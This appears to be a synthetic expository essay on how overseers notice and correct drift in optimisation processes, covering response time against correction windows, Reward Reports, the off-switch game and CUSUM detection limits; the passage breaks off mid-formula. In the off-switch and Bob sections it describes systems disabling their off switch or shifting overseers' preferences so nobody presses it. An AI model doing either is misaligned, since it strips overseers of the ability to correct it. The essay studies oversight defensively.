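# Temporal reflexivity: noticing and correcting a drifting optimisation process in time

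## What it means to notice drift in time

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which Norbert Wiener published in *Science* in May 1960, deals with people who set a fast machine to work and learn too late that it has been doing something they did not want. Wiener was a mathematician who had written *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in living things and machines. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But a machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and by then even sound criticism has no effect. He compared this to a car that may hit a wall before the driver can react to what they perceive and stop it.

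The ability to stop a machine helps only if people know in time that they should use it. Wiener illustrated this with ataxia, a disorder in which patients may have sound muscles but be unable to stand because they can no longer sense their body's position. He also described a bottle factory set to produce as much as possible. The owner can halt production on any day, but goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener offered no measurements, and the learning machines he knew best played checkers, but he needed little data to argue that a process can go wrong faster than its overseers notice. Evidence is needed to establish how often this happens in practice.

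### A video feed and its score

In an invented example, a company runs a video site and wants viewers to find videos they are glad to have watched. Nobody can measure this every night, so the engineers score the site's ranking software on minutes watched. The software adjusts itself daily, giving more prominence to whatever kept people watching the day before. For some months, minutes watched rise and viewers say in surveys that they like the site. Then the ranking begins to favour clips that promise an answer and delay it for ten minutes. Minutes watched keep rising, but more and more viewers say they regret the time they spent watching.

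The ranking software is an *optimisation process*, meaning anything that repeatedly changes its behaviour or its parts to score higher on some measure. AI training is another, and so is an organisation managed by targets. The *purpose* is what the people who set up the process, or who answer for it, want from it, which in this case is viewers who are glad they watched. Minutes watched are the *proxy*, the measurable quantity that stands in for the purpose. *Drift* is a growing gap between what the process does and its purpose, where nobody with the authority to approve the gap has approved it.

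The word "growing" separates drift from a proxy that was bad from the beginning. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) describes a delivery company that pays drivers a bonus for delivered parcels and counts a parcel as delivered once the driver scans its barcode at the address. On the first day of the scheme, a driver can scan the barcode and keep the parcel, which is a failure of the proxy that a good test before launch might catch. If drivers were honest at first and the habit of keeping parcels spread over a year, the company would have drift, and a test before launch would have found nothing wrong.

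An *overseer* is a person or body responsible for watching a process and able, at least on paper, to change or stop it. This definition combines two jobs that Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. They use "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or while a system runs, and "oversight" for governance and after-the-fact review, which mostly serves to detect and correct failures. They also point out that oversight meant to prevent harm needs some means of control. The definition includes "on paper" because some companies and agencies appoint a person to approve a computer's decisions without building the system to act on that person's judgement. A survey team that can read the results but cannot change the ranking has the opposite problem from Wiener's patient.

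Overseers also need a *baseline*, a fixed record of earlier purpose or behaviour to compare the present with. For the video site, this might be the owners' written aims and the survey answers from the first month.

### The phrase "temporal reflexivity"

The term "temporal reflexivity" comes from research in organisation studies on "temporal structures", the schedules, deadlines and calendars people use to organise their time at work. In *It's About Time*, Orlikowski and Yates (2002) argued that people produce these structures through their everyday actions, and that the structures then shape how people work. They defined temporal reflexivity as "the human potential for reinforcing and altering temporal structures", as quoted in *Navigating Paradoxical Tensions Through the Interplay of Temporal Structures* by Fraser, Ansari and Shultz.

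Reinecke and Ansari (2015) built on the idea in *When Times Collide*, a study of Fairtrade International, which connects producers in poorer countries with markets in richer ones. People there had to argue and negotiate to reconcile market deadlines with development work that moves from event to event at its own pace. Fraser and colleagues found something similar in a joint venture between a bank and an advertising business. Managers on both sides began to question how far ahead they habitually looked, and settled on a shared span that left room for both sets of milestones. Such questioning takes some effort because, as Bansal, Reinecke and colleagues (2022) observe in *Temporal Work*, people often take such patterns for granted and treat them as if they existed independently of anyone's choice. Someone at the video site who asks why the company surveys its viewers every quarter rather than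 every month is being temporally reflexive in this older sense.

In *Temporal reflexivity in journalism studies* (2019), the journalism scholars Matt Carlson and Seth C. Lewis use the phrase differently, to mean critical judgement about whether a development is a break with what came before, a continuation of it, or a mutation somewhere between the two. They were writing for researchers whose subject changes so quickly that a fad is hard to tell from a lasting shift.

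The term *temporal reflexivity* has no settled use in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Here it means the overseers' ability to compare a process's present course with its purpose, judge whether the difference is drift, and act before correction becomes impossible or impractical. The judgement about kinds of change is close to what Carlson and Lewis had in mind, and the freedom to change one's own schedule for checking comes from the organisational work, but the deadline for correction is added here.

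In alignment research, *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) defines a related idea, *correctability*, as the capacity of a system, with human oversight, to detect and repair its own misalignments over time. Correctability requires that people can see the state of the system, that drift produces signals they can detect, and that the system responds when they intervene. The paper considers a system that drifts silently worse than one that was misaligned from the start, because people may notice the drift too late. This is persuasive where people inspect a system closely at launch and then relax, but much less so where they keep testing on the same schedule. Correctability is also largely a property of the system, so the owners of a correctable video feed can still fail to correct it in time if they meet only four times a year.

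### Response time and the correction window

Overseers correct drift in time if they satisfy one condition:

response time < correction window

Both clocks start when the drift starts, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The *correction window* closes when nobody can any longer reverse the drift at acceptable cost. *Response time* ends when the correction has taken effect, and it has five parts:

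response time = detection lag + finding the cause + deciding + acting + taking effect

*Detection lag* is the time from the start of the drift to the moment an overseer recognises it. The order of the parts is close to the one in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026): detect, understand, decide, intervene. That paper allows for overlap between the steps, and for automatic limits or a precautionary shutdown that act on a warning before anyone understands the problem. It also makes clear why "taking effect" should be listed separately, since stopping the source may prevent further damage without undoing earlier consequences.

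Suppose the video site surveys its viewers every thirteen weeks, and drift begins the day after a survey. In week 13 the staff see a small dip in satisfaction and blame the holidays. In week 26 they see a larger dip and recognise a problem. They need five weeks to trace it to the clips that put off their answers, four to agree on a new score and three to build it. The ranking and the viewers' habits take another six weeks to settle, so the correction takes effect in week 44. That is eight weeks too late, because by week 36 so many makers of slower, more careful videos have lost viewers and left for other sites that the company could not win them back at a price it would pay.

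| Stage (weeks) | Quarterly survey | Quarterly survey, with rollback | Survey every four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | 26 | 26 | 8 |
| Finding the cause | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Deciding | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Acting | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Taking effect | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Response time | 44 | 37 | 26 |
| Correction window | 36 | 36 | 36 |

*Rollback* means returning a system to an earlier version. It lets the staff act before looking for the cause, but in this example the correction would still come a week late. Without rollback, if managers decided in one week instead of four, it would come five weeks late. Surveying every four weeks, while still waiting for a second bad result, would leave ten weeks to spare.

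The last column makes early detection look a little easier than it is. The gap between the feed and its purpose is smaller after eight weeks than after twenty-six, so the staff may not be able to tell it from ordinary variation. Checking more often also raises more false alarms, and there are formal limits on how well any overseer can do here. A real company would usually learn only afterwards that its window had closed in week 36, and people can disagree about what cost is acceptable. But overseers can find out their own response time in advance by rehearsing.

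Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and give examples of delay at each stage. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will not keep a room comfortable, however powerful the heating. A political party may skip a district because a months-old poll put it well ahead there, although a scandal has broken since. A military commander under surprise attack may have so many options that they fail to decide at all. A doctor may choose the right antibiotic, but the infection spreads while the patient waits for the medicine.

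With AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, the window may be a matter of hours. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure "time-to-review-and-patch", the time staff take to review and adequately fix a problem once an automated monitor has correctly flagged it. The agents keep working at machine speed until someone steps in, so a delay of a couple of hours could have severe results. Many flags arriving at once could also overwhelm the reviewers. The measure covers most of response time but leaves out detection lag, because it starts when the problem is flagged. A company could report an excellent time for a problem that had been growing for a month before the monitor caught it.

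Limited understanding, as well as speed, can hinder a quick diagnosis. Manheim and Homewood give the example of language models that change the code of complex software. People can test these changes, but watching them in real time achieves little because even the software's developers often do not understand what a change will affect.

Drift can also be too slow for its overseers to notice. Wiener thought the same kind of trouble would arise whenever two controllers worked together on very different time scales, whichever was faster. His example was science, in which fifty years are like a day in a person's life, so a single scientist sees only a small part of the process and can only partly judge whether it still serves human ends. Similarly, a manager who stays in a post for three years has time to act on a change that takes twenty, but isn't there long enough to see how far things have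 moved.

### Four things that can change

Suppose the video site's survey results have fallen by ten points since the first month. Several changes could have caused the drop, and they need different remedies.

The system may have changed, as in the example so far, where the ranking software adjusted itself every night until it was showing a different kind of clip. Rollback helps in this case because an earlier version behaved better.

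The proxy's link to the purpose may have changed even though the software did not. Suppose viewers start watching the site on television and leave it running while they cook or sleep. A minute watched used to be fair evidence that somebody was enjoying a clip, but now it is weak. An engineer who compares this month's software with last year's will find no difference, and restoring the old version won't help, so the company needs a new proxy.

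The purpose may have changed. The owners may decide to turn the site into a service for schools, which people who come for entertainment will like less. If people entitled to make such a change make it knowingly, it is a *legitimate revision*, and the right response is to write a new baseline. Chin and colleagues count the ability to re-set goals as part of being in control. They give the example of a tourist who lacks this ability and loses a whole holiday by refusing to leave a blocked road to the airport. They also note that re-setting goals can go wrong gradually, as when a community of researchers moves from publishing good work to publishing as much as possible. Each step can seem reasonable to the people who take it, so a change of goal does not show whether anyone was entitled to make it. How to decide whether they were entitled is a philosophical question.

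The overseer's standards may have changed too. Reviewers who watch clips that delay their answers every day may come to find them normal, and pass this year what they would have rejected last year. Viewers who answer surveys can get used to them in the same way. If standards loosen as fast as the feed gets worse, the ratings stay flat and nobody sees a gap. The video site could guard against this by keeping a set of old clips and their original ratings, and asking its reviewers to rate the clips again from time to time. The clips haven't changed, so if the new ratings are consistently higher, the reviewers' standards have loosened.

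## Philosophical arguments about drift and effective oversight

A ten-point fall in viewers' satisfaction counts as drift only if the video site exists to satisfy viewers. The owners would say it does, but someone who had studied the ranking software for a year without meeting them might say it exists to keep people watching.

### What drift is measured against

The British management consultant Stafford Beer would have sided with the outsider. He wrote in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) that "the purpose of a system is what it does". He thought it pointless to credit a system with a purpose it constantly fails to achieve, and wanted people to start from observed behaviour instead of good intentions. On this view, a company with a high accident rate cannot defend itself by listing safety among its values.

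Taken literally, the dictum makes it impossible to say that a system has drifted. If a system's purpose is whatever it does, its behaviour can never depart from its purpose. An observer could report that the feed did one thing in January and another in December, but not that anything had gone wrong. The observer also couldn't distinguish a feed that had drifted towards time-wasting clips from one that its owners had deliberately turned into a service for schools.

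Beer's own examples leave more room for talking about drift. A car company supplied spare parts by moving them between repair shops, so slowly that Beer's car developed new faults before the garage could mend the old ones. He supposed that the company saw this as a way to tie up less money in stock, but to him, as a customer, it was a system for not supplying spare parts. He concluded that observers attribute purposes to systems. If so, owners, viewers and regulators can each attribute a purpose to the feed and judge whether it has drifted from that purpose, but they also have to argue about whose purpose should count.

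The word "constantly" in Beer's dictum also matters. A feed that served viewers well for a year and then began to fail them has not constantly failed. The dictum has more force against owners who have seen bad survey results for three years and could have changed the ranking but left it alone. A critic can fairly say that these owners have accepted a new purpose, whatever purpose they state on their website. Intended purpose is therefore the better standard for noticing drift, and long-tolerated behaviour is good evidence about whether the owners still hold the intention they profess.

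The standard need not be permanent. In *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, Koch (2026) distinguishes changing a rule from changing the criterion used to judge such changes. Any definite judgement holds some criterion fixed while it is made, but that criterion can be reviewed later. The video company could compare its clips with its original aims in March and debate the aims in June. If it did both in one meeting, it could remove any gap between the clips and the aims by rewording the aims.

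### What a written record can do

Founders leave, and those who stay may remember their intentions as better than they were. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers write down what a system is optimising and why, and update the document after launch. A Reward Report lists the measures in the reward function, the formula that scores a learning system's behaviour. It also lists "oversight metrics", which the designers watch but leave out of the score. The report sets a date for the next review and names events that should prompt an earlier one, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold. A changelog records each update and the reason for it.

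The video site's report would list minutes watched as part of the score and viewers' regret among the oversight metrics. It might require a review within a week of a five-point rise in regret. Since the ranking software never trains on the regret figures, it has less opportunity to shift them without changing what viewers feel.

Designers already publish Model Cards, short descriptions of a trained model. Gilbert and colleagues argue that a new card for every version would not be enough, because the cards leave out why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it and what evidence would change their minds. They also want designers to track what they call exogenous feedback, in which the world outside the system changes in response to it. For instance, video makers may learn to stretch their clips because the ranking rewards length. Gilbert and colleagues worked with Meta's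 designers on an example report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot released in August 2022 to learn from its users' feedback. The report covers questions such as which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline and who could veto its public operation. A team that has settled those questions beforehand can save days at the deciding stage of its response.

A record cannot show that the original purpose was good, or that the people who wrote it were entitled to speak for everyone affected. Its wording can also be ambiguous, since "viewers who are glad they watched" might mean glad that evening or glad a year later. A changelog can document drift without stopping it if each entry gives a sensible reason for a small change and nobody compares the latest entry with the first. Gilbert and colleagues offer a template and worked examples, but they do not test whether teams that keep such reports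 notice drift sooner.

### When a system changes the people who judge it

Even with a perfect record, somebody has to decide whether the present course is acceptable, and the process may have changed that person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. Most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed, but in this model the system's actions can change them, so the person may later score the same action differently.

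Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first time the system shows him some, he scores its action at −100. But the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every further step at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, its total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead therefore does best by influencing Bob throughout. After the first step, an overseer who looked only at Bob's scores would see no sign of a problem. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time pursue roughly this objective.

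Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but it can go wrong in other cases. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one even if he began to change his mind. Relearning his preferences from time to time might not help, because Bob would ask for more of the same. The video company would have this problem if it wrote a new baseline each year from a survey of viewers whom the feed had already changed.

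Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each one either rewards unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system can do little. Their strictest proposal accepts a course of action only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would score it at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. They also point out that the same numbers could describe influence that seems welcome, as when a boy who hates piano lessons grows up grateful for them, so no one can tell education from manipulation by the numbers alone. The examples are tiny and assume that the designers know everyone's preferences exactly, so they prove that an objective can fail but don't show how often it does.

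Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, draw on psychology to raise a similar worry. People can feel in control of their choices when they are not, so a system that does what people intend may still reshape their intentions without their noticing. They propose measuring agency separately from satisfaction, by asking which worthwhile goals a person will still be able to pursue in future. They value each goal by both its worth and the person's capacity to achieve it. They add up these values after an action, multiplying by a penalty factor wherever a goal has lost value, so that a large gain in one goal cannot easily offset losses in others.

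The idea is sound, but the formula needs repair. Suppose a viewer has goals worth 5, 4 and 3, a total of 12, and the penalty factor is one half. An action that changes the values to 10, 2 and 1 scores 10 + 1 + 0.5 = 11.5, so the formula counts it as a loss. An action that changes them to 13, 0 and 0 scores 13 and counts as a gain, because halving a value of zero has no effect. The formula therefore penalises partial losses but not total ones, which are the most important to catch. Subtracting an amount for each unit of value lost would solve this.

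### Telling revision from manipulated approval

When people approve a change of purpose, four questions help establish whether the approval should count. Were they entitled to decide? Did they see the old purpose and the new one side by side? Would people whom the process had not influenced have approved too, given the same information? Can those who approved the change, or their successors, still reverse it?

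The owners who turn their video site into a service for schools do well on all four. They own the site, they know what they are giving up, the ranking software did not lead them to the decision, and they can return to entertainment if the schools lose interest. Other cases are less clear. Some viewers may say, after a year of clips that delay their answers, that they like the feed as it is. They are entitled to their tastes, but few of them remember the old feed, and new viewers shown both versions might prefer the old one. Such a preference, though not proof of manipulation, would give the company a reason to restore the old feed for some willing viewers for a month and then ask them again.

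The question about uninfluenced people causes the most trouble, because it can count against real learning. Someone who has spent a year watching long documentaries may value them in a way that a newcomer can't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, counts a change of values as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically their own. This is a fair description of learning, but it relies partly on the user's feelings, which Mitelut and colleagues give reasons to distrust as evidence. The timing of the question may also matter, because *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards a personal focus. A board that uses a chatbot to prepare for its annual review could wait a few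 days before voting.

People sometimes have good reason to distrust what they will later approve of. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, uses the story of Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards them. Chang concludes that a system open to revision should still protect some commitments from revisers whose capture is foreseeable. But any board could call its successors captured and bind them to its own mistakes, much as the system in the example bound Bob to his first preferences. Odysseus's ropes were easier to justify because he named the influence beforehand and needed them only until the ship had passed. A company could similarly rule that nobody whose bonus depends on minutes watched may vote to drop the regret survey, and let the rule lapse after three years unless outsiders renew it.

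None of the four questions is decisive alone. A change that fails on entitlement or knowledge is not a legitimate revision, but one that fails only on independence might be either learning or manipulation. Reversibility matters most in that case, because people who can still undo the change have time to find out which it was.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and names four things that a person needs in order to oversee a system effectively, and that are enough when combined: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three together make the person morally responsible for what happens, so the paper sums up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All of these come in degrees, and how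 much is enough depends on the setting.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. A person watching a factory robot can get much of this by looking. When change is slow, looking at today's output is not enough, because a single clip doesn't show that last year's clips were better. The overseer needs the baseline and a way to see many cases together. Sterz and colleagues propose that software preselect the outputs a person should review. This saves effort but could do harm here, because if the filter doesn't flag clips that have changed only a little, the reviewer never sees the drift. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged clips would guard against that.

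Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on any available course and carry it through. They describe someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Oversight that lasts several years faces other difficulties besides boredom. A team may decide in spring to change the score and find in autumn that other work has pushed the change aside, or that the person who understood the decision has left. The definition covers individuals, though Sterz and colleagues say that others could adapt it to groups. Slow drift requires that adaptation, because the organisation has to follow through even when none of its staff stays long enough to do so.

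An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. Conflicting roles can undermine these intentions, as when a manager who must hire the best candidates also has to watch the hiring software for unfairness. Intentions can also weaken over time, because overseers of a system that has long run without trouble may develop what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Making overseers account for their decisions can help, but Sterz and colleagues note that they may hesitate to override the system if every override means writing a report. To avoid this, a video company could ask its reviewers for reasons when they pass a clip as well as when they reject one.

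Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A disconnected stop button gives overseers no causal power. When change is slow, even a working button may not give them enough, because stopping a video feed doesn't bring back the video makers who have left. Overseers need power over the score the system optimises, the data and the earlier versions, and they need to keep that power as other people come to depend on the system. With more capable systems, they also have to consider whether the system will prevent them from using it.

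### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine does better by leaving its off switch in working order. In their game a robot has thought of an action but is unsure how much the action is worth to a human. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or presses the switch. Being off is worth zero to both of them, because the robot's only aim is to do well by the human. Let U be the action's worth to the human and π(U) the probability that the human allows an action of that worth. Then

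gain from waiting = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The robot compares the average result of waiting with the better of its other two options.

Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10, and the human either never makes a mistake or makes the wrong choice one time in ten.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human never errs | Wait, human errs 10% of the time |
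|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is 60% confident its action is good has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 if it acts at once. If it waits for a human who never errs, it gets +10 in the good cases and zero in the bad ones, an average of 6. With the less reliable human, the average is 5. At 95% confidence, waiting for the perfect human gains only half a point, and waiting for the less reliable one loses half a point. With these payoffs, a robot that thinks its action is more likely good than bad gains by waiting only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's own chance of being wrong, so a robot with no doubts never gains by waiting.

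Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They then allow for a human who errs less often when more is at stake, and let the robot's belief about the action's worth, U, follow a normal distribution. The gain becomes σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C), where σ² is the robot's uncertainty about U, π′ is how steeply the human's permission rises with U, μ is the robot's best estimate of U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is worthwhile when the robot is unsure and the human's choices are informative. They add that a robot should not always defer, since it would be irresponsible to put a big red button in a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool.

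Designers could deliberately keep a robot uncertain, but this would make it less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the trade-off as one in which a robot that is too certain has less reason to defer to an irrational human, while one that is too uncertain consults people so often that it is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from.

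The off-switch game has a single round, but drift takes many, during which the gain from waiting for approval can shrink. The system may become more certain as it collects data. Its overseers may become careless and approve everything, so that waiting has the same result as acting at once. The system may also learn about people's wishes from other sources. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot might then do best to disable the switch, learn what it can and decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that a robot facing an imperfectly rational human will keep its switch only if it is uncertain, and leaves repeated play for later work.

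The game also assumes that the robot is trying to benefit the human. But the video site's ranking software is scored on minutes watched, and a feed that is switched off adds none, so accepting correction can only lower its score. A system that can change its overseers' preferences, as in Bob's case, can also avoid correction without touching the switch, because nobody will want to press it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

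An overseer may never have enough power and enough knowledge at the same time. David Collingridge made this the central problem of *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harmful effects well enough to know what to change. Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time a technology's harmful effects are plain, so much depends on it that change has become slow and expensive.

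In this report's terms, the correction window has closed or nearly closed by the time the detection lag ends. The video company's case was milder. With quarterly surveys, it recognised the problem ten weeks before the window closed, but it needed eighteen weeks to fix it.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and recommended protecting the ability to correct mistakes. He advised decision-makers to prefer options whose errors show up quickly and are easy to undo, to keep alternatives available, and to avoid relying entirely on one system. For the video site, that might mean guaranteeing the makers of slower videos a minimum income for their first year. If the guarantee kept them on the site ten weeks longer, the window for correction would close in week 46, so a correction in week 44 would arrive in time. The company would have to fund the guarantee every year,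 including years without drift, and will be tempted to stop paying when it is under pressure to cut costs.

Advocates of responsible innovation, including Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, put more weight on the early stage. They want developers to explore possible consequences, question their own assumptions, involve the public and respond to what they learn while a technology is still taking shape. This can help developers learn some things earlier, but it helps less with effects that arise only once millions of people have adapted to the technology.

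One can also object that knowledge and power are less all-or-nothing than the dilemma implies. Overseers usually have a period in which they know something and can still act on it. That period is easier to use with software than it was with roads and factories, because developers can try a change on a small group of users and withdraw it. But withdrawing the code does not undo the habits or business decisions that people have built around it, so the dilemma is milder for the software than for those habits and decisions.

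### Setting the terms in advance

When a system acts continually, it is also unclear what the overseer should look at. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dozens of messages an hour. Over a week it declines a series of meetings. Each refusal is reasonable, because the slot was taken or the topic was minor, but most of them affect students who want supervision, since students tend to ask at short notice. The leader cares a great deal about supervising students and would reject this pattern, but could not see it from any single refusal.

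Approving every message would be too detailed a review to reveal the pattern, and would defeat the purpose of having an agent. If the leader looked only at the overall pattern, she would find the harm after it had happened. Baum and colleagues conclude that overseers must set terms before the agent starts, as well as react to what it does. These terms, which they call a "normative agenda", state what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values should guide it in cases the rules don't cover, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. The leader might write that supervision requests take priority over journalists, and that the agent must stop and ask her once it has declined three students in a week.

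The argument draws on a philosophical account of *meaningful human control*, which requires a system to track the relevant reasons of the relevant people, meaning that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The account also requires that at least one person involved in designing or running the system understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. Some reasons are close to an action, such as a reason to brake now, while others are more distant, such as a plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car could respond well to every reason to brake, merge or yield and still fail to serve the plan for the trip. Drift often happens in the same way, through a series of steps that are each defensible but together lead in the wrong direction.

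Nobody can write a complete agenda on the first day, so Baum and colleagues have the overseer revise it in a repeated cycle of setting terms, letting the agent run and inspecting the results. The agent may flag a doubtful action during a session, the overseer checks its work at the end of each working period, and longer reviews draw on the shorter ones to look for patterns across many periods. If the overseer's job or institution changes, the overseer rewrites the agenda more broadly. Revisions have to take effect quickly enough, or the next inspection will examine behaviour from before the change.

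This answers the problem of scale well, but it answers Collingridge less completely. The leader can write a rule about supervision only if she foresees the conflict or has already seen a week of refusals. If nobody foresaw a harm, the agenda can only prevent it from happening again. That may be enough when the first occurrence is easy to repair, as a missed meeting usually is, but not when half a dozen forwarded manuscripts have put confidential work into circulation. Repeated revision also carries the same risk as the changelog, so the overseer should keep the first agenda and compare the current one with it at the longest interval.

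Baum and colleagues raise the serious objection to their own framework that agendas, inspection records and revision histories look like control whether or not anyone is exercising it, and that an organisation can turn them into a ritual that satisfies an auditor and changes nothing. They concede that the framework does not prevent this illusion, but argue that it makes the illusion easier to recognise. An agenda written as reasons looks different from a checklist, and reading the agent's conduct as a whole differs from filing logs. The overseer also remains answerable, and so owes those affected an explanation even if every form was in order and nobody was at fault.

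The reply works only if somebody looks, and the overseer who believes that she is in control has little reason to look. The students who never got a meeting have more reason. Baum and colleagues accept that such people need recognised standing and resources to challenge the agent's conduct, and that no technical design can supply these. Their definition of tracking also suggests a direct check. If the agent's behaviour depends on the agenda, changing the agenda should change the behaviour. The leader could tighten one term without warning her staff and see whether the following week's messages differ. If they don't, the agenda is not guiding the agent.

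### Whether oversight needs temporal reflexivity

Some oversight doesn't need temporal reflexivity. A worker who hits the stop button when a robot arm swings towards a colleague doesn't compare anything with a baseline or judge whether a revision is legitimate, but Sterz and colleagues count even such a reflex as effective oversight. Overseers also need little temporal reflexivity for a system that cannot change and works in a setting that hardly changes, or for one that automatically shuts down and returns to a tested version every night. With nightly resets, though, somebody had to judge beforehand that a day between resets was short enough, and somebody must notice if that stops being true.

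Temporal reflexivity is very hard to do without when a process can drift over months or years. An overseer who doesn't compare the process with its purpose will miss the drift. One who cannot tell drift from revision will correct the wrong things or nothing, and one who acts too late will have only a record of the failure. Luck or an automatic limit may prevent harm in a particular case, but neither counts as oversight by a person.

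Temporal reflexivity is also not sufficient for effective oversight, because people can have the ability to correct drift without wanting to use it. Of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, it requires epistemic access, causal power and self-control together, before the correction window closes, but it does not require fitting intentions. The managers of the video site might understand the drift perfectly and have time to reverse it, but prefer the advertising income. Overseers can also prevent drift from a purpose that was bad to begin with. If the owners of a feed designed it to exploit lonely people, a team that keeps it to that purpose has prevented drift, but the viewers would need a different kind of protection.

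## Mathematical limits on detecting and correcting drift

If a video company surveys its viewers more often, it has to distinguish smaller changes from ordinary variation. Factories have the same problem. A bottling machine never fills two bottles exactly alike, so its operator has to decide when a run of slightly overfull bottles means the machine needs adjusting. Statisticians have studied this decision for about a century, and can calculate how long it will take, on average, to notice a change of a given size.

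### Adding up small deviations

The simplest tool is the Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm when a single reading lies more than three standard deviations from the baseline average. (The standard deviation measures how widely readings usually scatter around their average.) It catches large jumps but misses a long run of readings that are all slightly high. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or *CUSUM*, which adds such readings up. After each reading the overseer calculates

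new sum = max(0, old sum + y − k)

where y is the distance of the reading above the baseline average, in standard deviations. The overseer subtracts a small allowance, k, each time so that ordinary variation does not pile up. The alarm goes off when the sum passes a threshold, h. A second sum does the same for readings below the average.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, works through an example with a baseline average of 50, a standard deviation of 5, k = 0.5 and h = 5. The first seven readings come from the unchanged process and leave the sum at 0.14. The true average then jumps to about 56.5. The eighth reading is 59.8, which is 1.95 standard deviations above the baseline, so the sum becomes 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.59. The sum then rises to 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, passing the threshold of 5 on the fifth reading after the jump. No single reading comes near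 65, where a Shewhart chart would signal.

The next table gives the average number of readings before an alarm. The CUSUM figures come from the statistics software company SAS. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance* has matching figures for the standard CUSUM chart (k = 0.5, h = 5) and compares them with those for a Shewhart chart.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Shewhart | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8 |
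|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 368 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 | 16 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

Suppose the video company surveys a fresh sample of viewers every week and uses the standard CUSUM chart. If nothing changes, it will get a false alarm about once in nine years. It will catch a shift of one standard deviation in about ten weeks, but a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation will take 139 weeks, or two years and eight months. If it surveyed viewers only every three months, catching even the larger shift would still take about ten surveys, which is more than two and a half years.

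In the earlier example, the company could spend at most 18 weeks on detection, so the smallest jump it can expect to correct in time is about three quarters of a standard deviation. Because the table gives averages, the company would still be late in some cases.

If it lowered the threshold to h = 4, it would catch a shift of one standard deviation in 8.4 weeks and a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in 74 weeks, but it would get a false alarm about every three years instead of every nine. That may be a good choice if a false alarm takes a few days' work, but it is a bad one if staff learn to ignore alarms.

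No better chart can remove this trade-off. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, review the proofs that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same rate of false alarms. The proofs assume that readings are independent and that the overseer knows how they behave before and after the change. When false alarms are rare,

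delay ≈ ln(readings between false alarms) ÷ information per reading

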